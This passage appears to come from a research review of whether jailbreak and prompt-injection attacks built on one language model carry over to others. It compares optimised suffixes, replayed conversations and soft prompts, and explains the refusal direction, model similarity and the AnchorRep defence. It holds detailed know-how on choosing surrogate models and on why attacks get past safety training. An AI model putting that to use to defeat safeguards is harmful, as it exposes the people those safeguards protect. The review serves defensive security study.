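The judging was careful, since an answer had to pass a filter for refusal phrases, then a check by GPT-4 Turbo, then a human review. The requests were chosen less carefully, because the test set included the 25 on which the researchers had optimised the suffix. The researchers also report no success rates without a suffix. The rates on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini are so low that a few requests the models would have answered anyway could account for them.

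The 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo is too large to dismiss that way. But the same suffix reached only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, from the same developer, so the result doesn't show that optimised strings now transfer well in general. Vicuna was also trained on ChatGPT data, which made GPT-3.5 Turbo the target it was most likely to resemble.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat's own weights, I-GCG succeeded on 100% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG, but the suffix it optimised on Vicuna did no better than GCG's on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A search that makes better use of the weights doesn't necessarily produce strings that transfer better, though one suffix per method is weak evidence for ranking the methods. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, among 100 suffixes generated per request from different random starts, some were much more potent than others,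 even on the model used to optimise them.

### Open models attacked with one another's strings

With open models on both sides, researchers can measure success in every direction, including on each target's own weights. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, did this for five models of about 7 billion parameters, with 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. They report success when the attacker may put the string either before or after the request, and how much the extra placement added. Subtracting one from the other gives the rates for an ordinary suffix:

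| Built on | Tested on DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-2 | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

Success depended much more on the target than on the surrogate. Strings from every surrogate succeeded on 33% to 44% of requests to Mistral and on none to Llama-2. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report how often the models complied without any string, and Mistral may have complied with many of these requests anyway. Xu and colleagues note that the developer describes a slightly earlier Mistral model as having no built-in mechanism for refusing harmful requests. The results for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 are easier to interpret. Strings built on their own weights succeeded on 40% and 45% of requests, respectively,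 while strings built on other models almost never worked.

Strings built on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 worked on DeepSeek about twice as often as strings built on DeepSeek itself, so using its exact weights lowered the success rate by 9 points in this test. The likely reason is that GCG had difficulty optimising strings on DeepSeek and returned poor ones. For the other four targets, using the exact weights raised the success rate by 40 to 66 points over the best of the four surrogates.

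The Vicuna team trained this version from Llama-2's base weights, but sharing those weights did not ensure that strings transferred in both directions. Strings built on Llama-2 kept 60% of their success on Vicuna, while strings built on Vicuna worked 91% of the time there but never on Llama-2. This asymmetry fits what Meade and colleagues found, because Llama-2's chat version had preference optimisation and Vicuna did not.

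A result from Xu and colleagues seems to conflict with this zero. When they tried their Vicuna suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat protected by SCANS, a defence that adjusts a model's internal activations to strengthen refusal, refusals fell from 94% to 0%. They checked only for refusal phrases in that experiment, so it isn't clear how many answers were harmful.

Llama-2 also produced the strings that transferred best, or within a point of best, to each of the other four models. With only 100 requests per pair, a difference like the one between 20% and 19% on DeepSeek is not meaningful. *Snare* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3-8B, a newer model from the same developer, which produced the suffixes that transferred best to other architectures out of three open source models.

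The string's placement mattered a great deal for one target, Vicuna. When the attacker could also put the string in front of the request, success on Vicuna rose by 36 to 49 percentage points for suffixes from every other model. Llama-2's strings went from 24% to 73%. GCG had optimised these strings for the end of the request, and they came from four different models, so it seems unlikely that they all contained something specific that worked at the front. Perhaps almost any odd text in front of a request makes Vicuna less likely to refuse. Testing random tokens in that position would show whether the increase counts as transfer.

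### Comparing the studies

The table below adds two older studies of open models. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, replaced GCG with a faster search that adjusts the numerical vectors representing the suffix, then rounds each one to the nearest real token. They used 200 requests and counted an answer as a success only if one judge model classified it as fulfilling the request and another scored it as considerably harmful. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) reports GCG transfer from Vicuna to Mistral, counting any answer without refusal phrases as a success.

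| Study | Source and target | Task | Judge | Success on source, then target | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B to three larger Qwen3 models | Injection, universal | Software check of accounts | 47.5%, then 22.3–36.0% | 47–76% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Injection, universal | Software check of accounts | 47.5%, then 7.7% | 16% |
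| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Injection, universal | Software check of accounts | 47.5%, then under 2% | under 5% |
| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco sets to Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Starling-7B | Jailbreak | Llama-Guard, minus baseline | Source varies, then 0 points | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jailbreak | Phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, human | Source not reported, then 82% | at least 82% |
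| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna to GPT-4 Turbo | Jailbreak | Phrases, GPT-4 Turbo, human | Source not reported, then 8% | at least 8% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Vicuna to Mistral | Jailbreak | GPT-4 | 91%, then 34% | 37% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Vicuna to Llama-2 | Jailbreak | GPT-4 | 91%, then 0% | 0% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Mistral to Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | GPT-4 | 94%, then 1% | 1% |
| Chacko and colleagues | Vicuna to Mistral | Jailbreak | Two judge models | 48%, then 36.5% | 76% |
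| Chacko and colleagues | Vicuna to Llama-2 | Jailbreak | Two judge models | 48%, then 11.5% | 24% |
| Chacko and colleagues | Vicuna to Falcon | Jailbreak | Two judge models | 48%, then 8.5% | 18% |
| *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* | Vicuna to Mistral, one string per request | Jailbreak | Refusal phrases | 99%, then 51% | 52% |
| *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* | Vicuna to Mistral, one string for all | Jailbreak | Refusal phrases | 98%, then 87% | 89% |

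The retention figures for TAO-Attack are minimums because Xu and colleagues don't report the transferred suffix's success rate on Vicuna itself. That rate can't have exceeded 100%, so retention is at least the success rate on the target.

Rows from the same study can be compared, but the injection rows can't be compared with the jailbreak rows because the tasks differ and Hofer and colleagues had already discarded the injections that failed on the source model. Only Meade and colleagues subtracted compliance that occurs without an attack, so their zeros come from a stricter measure than the low percentages elsewhere.

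The studies by Eddoubi and colleagues and by Chacko and colleagues are partly comparable because they used the same versions of Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2. Their success rates from Vicuna to Mistral are nearly identical, at 34% and 36.5% respectively, but retention is 37% in the first study and 76% in the second. Retention is twice as high in the second study because its strings worked only about half as often on Vicuna, which is no help to an attacker. The GCG results in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* are an extreme example of the same effect, with 189% retention from Llama-2 to GPT-4.

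Vicuna's strings succeeded against Llama-2 on 0% of requests in one study and 11.5% in the other. The studies used different search methods, requests and judges, any of which could explain the gap. A lenient judge probably explains much of the 87% for Mistral in the last row, given how often Mistral answers without a stock refusal. That result also came from a single string optimised over many requests, and such strings may transfer better, as in the Qwen3 experiment.

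## Do readable attack prompts carry over better than optimised strings?

Optimised strings rarely work on well-defended models from other families. Recent studies report much higher success rates for readable prompts, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers ran and scored the tests, and readable prompts also depend on the source model. A readable prompt might do better because every chat model has learned to follow instructions and continue a conversation coherently, whereas a string of meaningless tokens may exploit details of one model's weights.

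### Forty conversations replayed on closed models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) builds attacks on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each attack is an invented conversation that ends with the harmful request. One model writes the conversation, the target responds, and a judge model scores the response from 0 (a full refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). The scores guide the next attempt, up to a limit of 100 per request. The search uses only the target's responses, so it doesn't need the weights.

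The researchers used 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. On gpt-oss-120B, the search reached a score of 5 for 72% of them and at least 4 for 90%. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could carry out with a little more research. The researchers then took 40 conversations that had scored 5 and sent them unchanged to five closed models:

| Target | Scored 5 | Scored 4 or 5 | Full refusals |
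|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 0 |
| gemini-3-flash | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 2 |
| gpt-5 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 25 |

The paper's main results count a score of 4 or 5 on the target model as a success, although a conversation had to score 5 on the source model to be included. On gpt-5, 70% of the conversations scored 4 or 5, but only 17.5% scored 5. A score of 4 is still a serious failure of the target's safety training.

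The 70% also leaves out requests for which the search found no top-scoring conversation. If those count as failures, the 28 successes on gpt-5 cover at most 56% of the 50 requests. The share may be lower, because some requests probably supplied more than one of the 40 conversations: 72% of the 50 requests is only 36.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from the invented conversations. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues don't report how the closed models responded to the plain requests. The last message of each conversation is a reworded version of the request. On gpt-oss-120B, 48% of these messages scored 4 or more when sent alone, while none of the plain requests did. The closed models might have answered many of these messages without the rest of the conversation.

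The researchers built the attacks on gpt-oss-120B and also used it as the judge. The search kept whatever this judge rated highest, so if it overrates certain kinds of answer, the closed models' scores are probably too high as well. The judge didn't rate everything highly, though, and scored most of the Claude models' answers as full refusals.

The source model shares a developer with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5, which might have helped the attacks on those two. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google's gemini-3-flash resisted the attacks no better than gpt-5 did.

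### Does the source model still matter?

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also replayed conversations between four open models. The table gives the share that scored 4 or 5:

| Built on | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

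The source model made little difference to how often readable prompts worked on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which were easy to attack from any source. But on each of the two gpt-oss models, conversations built on the other gpt-oss model worked at least four times as often as those built on Qwen or Llama. Readable prompts therefore seem to transfer better within a model family too, at least to targets that resist them, although two models from one developer are weak evidence for a general rule.

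Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Conversations built on gpt-oss-120B, the hardest of the four models to attack, worked on 46% to 72% of attempts on the other three, but conversations built on those three rarely worked on gpt-oss-120B. Optimised strings can show the same asymmetry. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that strings built on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which is less resistant, than strings built on Qwen did to Llama 3.2.

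### Prompts refined on Qwen2.5-14B

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined readable prompts with a search that uses weights. A model the team trained for the purpose first wrote a jailbreak in ordinary language. The search then adjusted the vectors that represent some of its words, along with 20 extra vectors at the front, to make Qwen2.5-14B more likely to agree and less likely to refuse. It then replaced each adjusted vector with the nearest real token. The finished prompts mix readable text with optimised tokens, so their success is only partly evidence about readable prompts.

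The researchers ran two versions of the search. The "stable" version favours prompts whose score would barely change if the vectors moved slightly, and the "sensitive" version favours prompts whose score would change sharply. They sent the results to 45 other models, including these:

| Target | Average | Sensitive version | Stable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% | 56.8% | 38.2% |
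| GPT-5.1 | 32.9% | 40.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 21.3% | 13.7% |

The sensitive version did worse on Qwen2.5-14B itself (48.4% against 71.6%) but better on every other model. The other version may have overfitted to the source model.

These rates don't show how much the optimisation helped against the closed models, because Wu and colleagues give the starting prompts' success rates only for open models. There, one can subtract. The table below shows four examples, using whichever version of the search did better:

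| Target | Starting prompt | Refined on Qwen2.5-14B | Refined on the target's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 48.3% | 61.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 53.1% | 50.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 34.5% | 37.8% | 67.6% |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 10.2% | 78.0% | 31.8% |

Refining the prompts on Qwen2.5-14B raised success by about 27 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 3 on GLM-4-9B. The starting prompts were already jailbreaks, so these gains isolate the effect of the optimisation and don't show how often the models would have answered a plain request.

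Prompts refined on Qwen2.5-14B beat prompts refined on the target's own weights on exactly half of the 36 open targets. With this search, the exact weights were no better than a surrogate's on a typical target. But the search made poor use of OpenChat's weights, reaching 31.8% with them when prompts from a different model reached 78.0%, so the comparison may understate what exact weights can add.

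A more serious reason for caution is that the published numbers are more regular than measurements should be. The average of two percentages with one decimal place should need a second decimal about half the time, but the average of the two versions' rates needs only one for all 45 transfer targets. In the tests on targets' own weights, the two versions differ by exactly 14.4 points on 21 of 37 models. Each test used 169 prompts, so chance alone should have spread those differences over several points. The way the researchers processed their results may explain this, but the rates deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment. Their finding that Claude was the hardest closed model to attack does agree with *ContextualJailbreak*.

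### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of readable prompt injections, a competition in which 464 people wrote attacks and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

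The organisers tested attacks from one model on the others and found strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. They also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. Hofer and colleagues cite those 95 to support their own finding that attacks built on small open models fail on the leading closed ones.

The 95 attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. The organisers gave the full dataset only to government institutes and appear to have published these attacks because they didn't transfer, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the attacks on Qwen worked on other models. The evidence for widely shared strategies may overstate how common transfer would be for an attacker working on a single surrogate because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for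 the next.

### Comparing readable prompts with strings

On GPT-5, strings optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time, while the replayed conversations from *ContextualJailbreak* succeeded 70% of the time. Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the two studies other than readability. Even the readable injections that Hofer and colleagues refined on GPT-5 itself succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, so in their setting, making the attack readable and building it on the target raised success by only a few points.

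The biggest difference is the task. An injection has to make the agent carry out the right action with the right details, while a jailbreak only has to produce text that a judge model scores highly. The strings also came from a much smaller source model, with 4 billion parameters compared with about 120 billion for the conversations. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) notes that readable transfer attacks often rely on a powerful source model such as GPT-4. It also presents a way to optimise strings on several models with different vocabularies at once, which improves their transfer to closed models. Optimised strings can therefore transfer better than those from one small model do.

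Hofer and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on the source model, Qwen3-4B, using the same tasks and software checks. Readable injections succeeded about 45% of the time and optimised strings about 24%, even though only the string search used the model's weights. The readable attacks also took less computing time, about 0.6 hours per single-task search compared with 1.5 for the strings. But they replayed only the strings on other models, so the study has no matching transfer rate for readable injections.

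It does describe which readable injections worked on which model. Injections that claimed authority over the agent often succeeded on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5. The ones that worked on GPT-5 made the attacker's action look like part of the user's own task. Readable attacks can therefore also be model-specific, because different kinds of persuasion work on different models.

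Based on these studies, readable jailbreaks probably transfer between model families more often than optimised strings do, but the studies don't show how much more often. Measuring the difference would require building both kinds of attack on the same source model, for the same requests and with the same number of tries, then scoring the results on the same targets with the same judge.

### What this implies for stolen weights

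Stolen weights can't add much where readable prompts already transfer well. The replayed conversations scored 4 or 5 on gpt-4o-mini 90% of the time, so having its exact weights could have raised that rate by at most 10 percentage points. The limit for gpt-5 is 30 points, but it rises to 82.5 if the attacker needs a score of 5. On Claude Opus 4.7, there was a lot of room for improvement at either threshold.

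A copy of the model could also help an attacker who never calculates a gradient. On gpt-oss-120B, conversations built on other models worked at most 24% of the time, while the search run on gpt-oss-120B itself eventually succeeded on 90% of requests. The comparison is uneven because the search had up to 100 attempts per request, and after the first 10 it had succeeded on only 40%. But it suggests that many attempts on the exact target can find attacks that work on a surrogate would miss. Customers of a closed model can make those attempts through its API, but a stolen copy would allow any number of them in private.

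## Why do some attacks carry over and others not?

The tests so far show how much transfer varies, but not why. Researchers have examined three possible causes: the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, how similar the two models are internally, and where the attack enters the model. If any of these reliably predicted transfer, an attacker could use it to choose a surrogate, and a developer could use it to estimate how much stolen weights would help attackers.

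### The refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In a model with 7 billion parameters the list typically has 4,096 entries, and one can think of it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests tend to land in different parts of that space. To find the refusal direction, researchers record the activations at the last token of many requests, all at the same layer, and subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

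v = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(harmful) − (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ(harmless)

Here n and m are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and each a is the list of activations for one request. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, while subtracting v makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones, so the direction helps cause refusal. A suffix might work by using text to shift the activations in the same way as subtracting v.

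*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tests this idea with two measures. One, the suffix push, is how far a suffix moves the activations back along the refusal direction. The other, the orthogonal shift, is how far it moves them in all other directions. If aᵢ stands for the activations of request i alone and aᵢⱼ for those of the same request with suffix j, then

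push = aᵢ · v − aᵢⱼ · v

orthogonal shift = ‖ (aᵢⱼ − p(aᵢⱼ)) − (aᵢ − p(aᵢ)) ‖

where p(a) is the part of a that lies along v. Suppose there were only two dimensions and v were (1, 0). If a request alone gives (5, 1) and the request with a suffix gives (2, 5), the push is 5 − 2 = 3 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

The researchers used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, making 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't built for, 990,000 combinations per model, and checked which measures predicted success.

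Suffixes that produced a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. In an analysis of the push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. The orthogonal shift mattered less. In an analysis of all the measures together, a larger shift was associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama 2. On Vicuna, the best predictor was how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without a suffix. Together, the measures accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation on three of the models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2, where suffixes transferred least.

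A suffix built for one request about fraud worked only slightly better on another request about fraud than on one about weapons. Similarity in meaning between the two requests never accounted for more than 5% of the variation. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on Mistral-7B, where suffixes built for one request worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, with little difference between topics. These suffixes seem to exploit something that has little to do with the subject of the request.

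To test whether the push causes success, the researchers altered GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push on Llama 3.2. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 combinations, while the setting that favoured the push most lowered it to about 1%. This supports the idea that the push causes success, but the gain was small and the researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results. Rewording requests to activate the refusal direction less also helped, though the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2).

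Nearly all of this evidence concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model. The researchers tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Transfer succeeded more often from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, and the push again predicted which suffixes succeeded. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, there were too few successes to find any pattern.

The researchers describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, so a suffix that overcomes its refusals may be stronger than it needs to be for a weakly aligned model. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, and an easy target would produce the same asymmetry even if Llama's suffixes were no stronger than the others.

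The refusal direction helps explain why a string works on the model where researchers measured its effect on the activations. It does not by itself explain why the string also works on another model, which has its own activations and its own refusal direction. Tokens that GCG selected to move one model's activations may also move another's in the right way because the two models represent text alike.

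### Measuring whether two models are alike

Comparing activations directly is difficult, because two models may use lists of different lengths, and even with equal lengths the tenth number in one model has no reason to mean the same as the tenth in the other. Angell and colleagues got around this by comparing which inputs each model places close together. For each prompt, they found the k prompts with the nearest activations in one model, did the same in the other model, and counted how often the two agreed:

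similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

G₁ is the set of all pairs "prompt, one of its nearest neighbours" in the first model, and G₂ is the same for the second. Take four invented prompts and k = 1:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Tax question | Loan question | Bread recipe |
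| Loan question | Tax question | Tax question |

The models share three pairs, and each has one pair that the other lacks, if "tax, loan" and "loan, tax" count as different pairs. That makes five distinct pairs, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Stretching or rotating one model's whole space would not change the score, because every prompt would keep the same neighbours.

Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. They chose harmless prompts so that the score wouldn't depend on how the models refuse. They took the activations about 80% of the way through each model. They chose that depth because it predicted transfer best, which will have made the result look somewhat stronger than it is.

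They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each from 20 open models in the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, over two million responses in total. They tested whether an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, but they built none of the attacks on a particular source model. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that an attack that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than an attack that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successful attacks from failed ones perfectly.

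High similarity between two models may be enough for attacks to carry over, but it isn't required. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, and some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, AUROC rose fairly steadily with similarity. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and four of their 15 pairs are within one family.

These AUROC results don't show how often attacks succeed. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 attacks on a target and only two work, but those two were the strongest on the source. AUROC would be perfect, though almost none of the attacks carried over. A high AUROC helps an attacker choose which attacks to send, but it can't be used to calculate retention or the gain from exact weights.

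Similar models also tend to be related in other ways. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B come from the same developer and have probably been through similar safety training, and either of these connections could explain why the same attacks work on both. Angell and colleagues got stronger evidence by training some models to imitate others, which raised both similarity and transfer.

### A correlation that reverses between families

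Wertheizer and colleagues built GCG suffixes separately on 20 open models and compared how well the suffixes transferred between models with how similar the models were. Their main similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two models represent the same requests as similar. Like the neighbour measure, it ignores rotation. The rank correlation between CKA and transfer was +0.91 within model families but −0.34 across them, so suffixes tended to transfer slightly better between less similar models from different families. Three other similarity measures gave correlations with the same signs.

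The correlation between transfer and the similarity of models' representations is +0.91 without Hermes-2, a derivative of Mistral, and +0.78 with it. The researchers excluded Hermes-2 because suffixes transferred from it to its relatives far better than from its relatives to it, even though its representations closely resemble theirs. Excluding a model because its transfer doesn't follow similarity is bound to make the relationship look stronger.

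Differences between the families are a bigger problem. The correlation covers 26 pairs, and 15 of them pair two Mistral models, whose CKA with one another rounds to 1.00. In the transfer rates Wertheizer and colleagues publish, averaged over both directions, suffixes succeeded at least 29% of the time in each of those 15 pairs and at most 19% of the time in each of the other 11. A variable that recorded only whether a pair belonged to the Mistral family would therefore have a rank correlation of about 0.86 with transfer. Most of the +0.91 may just mean that most Mistral models are easy to attack.

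A fairer test holds the target fixed and varies the source. On Zephyr, another Mistral derivative, suffixes from its six relatives worked 57% of the time on average, and suffixes from the 12 models outside the family worked 56% of the time. Relatives also had no advantage on NeuralChat, which is from the same family. Starling and OpenChat are an exception. Their representations are practically identical on one of the study's measures. Suffixes from Starling worked on OpenChat 73% of the time, compared with an average of 42% for suffixes from outside the family. Suffixes from OpenChat worked on Starling 78% of the time, compared with 44% for those from outside. Perhaps similarity helps only when two models are extremely similar.

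Easy targets can also explain the negative correlation across families. On the same measure, the Llama models are much closer to Qwen and Yi (72% to 84%) than to the Mistral models (8% to 14%). Yet suffixes transferred less often between the Llama models and Qwen or Yi (about 8% of the time on average) than between the Llama and Mistral models (about 26%), because almost any suffix worked on some of the Mistral models. Eddoubi and colleagues had also found that success depended more on the target than on the surrogate.

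This contradicts the results of Angell and colleagues less directly than it might seem. They used ready-made jailbreaks, mostly readable or encoded text, and measured whether the attacks that were strong against one model were also strong against another. How easy a target is to attack in general has little effect on that measure but a large effect on the raw success rates in AnchorRep.

### Does reducing similarity stop transfer?

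Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence, AnchorRep, on the idea that similar representations cause attacks to transfer. It adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and trains them to make its representations of harmful requests less like those of another model, the anchor. The training also pulls harmful requests towards the refusal direction and keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's. It uses only 30 harmful requests and no adversarial suffixes. On Mistral-7B, AnchorRep cut the success rate of transferred suffixes from roughly 36% to 1%.

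That would be good evidence of causation if reducing similarity were what stopped the attacks. To find out what each part of the training contributed, the researchers trained Mistral-7B again with more or less weight on the similarity term, leaving the rest unchanged:

| Weight on reducing similarity | Similarity to the anchor on harmful requests | Success of transferred attacks | Change in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful |
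|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| Chosen for the defence | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Transfer fell to zero even when the training had no similarity term. No transferred attacks succeeded against the two versions that stayed most similar to the anchor, but a few succeeded against the two least similar. The rest of the training was evidently enough to block the attacks, most likely because it made the model refuse more.

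The similarity term still has a use. Without it, the model refused far more harmless requests, and a model that refuses almost anything suspicious will resist transferred attacks whatever the reason they transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues say the term keeps the refusal training in check, and at the chosen weight it seems to do that. But a defence can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong, so the low transfer rate doesn't show that this theory of why attacks transfer is right.

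They also report that reducing similarity alone brought attack success close to zero. But reducing it enough to do this also made the model's ordinary answers worse, and a model that can't answer properly can't give useful harmful answers either.

The defence lowered the success of attacks built directly on the defended models in 21 of 25 combinations of attack method and model. GCG's success on Mistral, for example, fell by 36 points. This also counts against the theory, because these attacks don't depend on similarity between models, so a defence that only removed shared structure should hardly affect them. The defence seems to make models harder to attack in general, not just from a surrogate.

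Across all the configurations the researchers tried, anchors less similar to the defended model tended to give stronger protection, but among anchors from the model's own family, more similar ones did. For Vicuna, using an undefended copy of itself as the anchor reduced transfer by 8 points, more than any of the three other anchors did. Moving the representations at all may matter more than which model they move away from.

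A better test would lower a model's similarity to a surrogate without changing how readily it refuses or how well it resists attacks built on its own weights. If attacks from the surrogate then transferred less well, the lower similarity would be the likely cause.

### Attacks on the text and attacks on the activations

Some attacks do not transfer even between models that represent text in much the same way. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that transfer depends on where the attack acts. They argue that an attack on the input, meaning the text or picture the model receives, can transfer. An attack on the representation changes the model's internal numbers directly, and they argue that it won't transfer unless the two models' internal spaces line up.

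They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into internal numbers φ(x) and then combines these with weights w to produce its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network computes the same function but stores its internal numbers differently, through an invertible matrix Q:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any altered input that fools one therefore fools the other. But if an attacker adds the same δ to both networks' internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which usually differ.

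An attack on a network's internal numbers may not carry over to a second network, even when an attack on the input does. Suppose the first network computes the internal numbers φ(x) = (3, 1) and multiplies them by the weights w = (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3), and uses the weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. If an attacker adds (2, 0) to the internal numbers of both networks, the first output rises to 5 but the second stays at 3, because the second network gives the changed number zero weight. If the attacker instead alters the input so that the first network computes (5, 1), the second computes (1, 5), and both outputs rise to 5.

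In a real model, the mismatch would be spread over thousands of dimensions. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an effect on the second whose average size is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the average size is about 1.2% of the original.

The same pattern appeared when Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Altered pictures worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on those they were built on. Changes to the internal numbers mostly failed to transfer. Some changes made in the first layer did transfer, and the networks had probably diverged least there. Building the attack on up to seven classifiers at once made no clear difference.

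For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that an attacker feeds into the model before the request, where the vectors for real tokens would normally go. The attacker's search can set these vectors to any values, including ones that correspond to no token. Gupta and colleagues built soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight models and tried them on unrelated models with vectors of the same length. The prompts made the source models' answers more harmful, to varying degrees, but almost never had this effect on the other models.

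Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model further on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 versions. Soft prompts built on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the source. The versions' activations also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

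CKA separated the two groups much less clearly. It was above 0.99 between the versions, but also as high as 0.99 between some independently developed models. Those models apparently arrange prompts in nearly the same pattern but orient the pattern differently, as in the example of the swapped numbers. So two models can score as almost identical on a measure that ignores rotation, even when a soft prompt for one is useless on the other. Such a measure may still suit text attacks, because each model translates the text into its own internal numbers.

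Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their soft-prompt searches were unstable. Their proof also assumes that the two networks give identical outputs for every input. Models trained on similar data tend to give similar outputs for ordinary text, but their training doesn't require this for strings of meaningless tokens. The theory therefore explains how a text attack can transfer but doesn't predict that it will, and the 2026 tests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that optimised strings often don't transfer. The theory also suggests that readable prompts might transfer better because they look more like the text to which models respond similarly.

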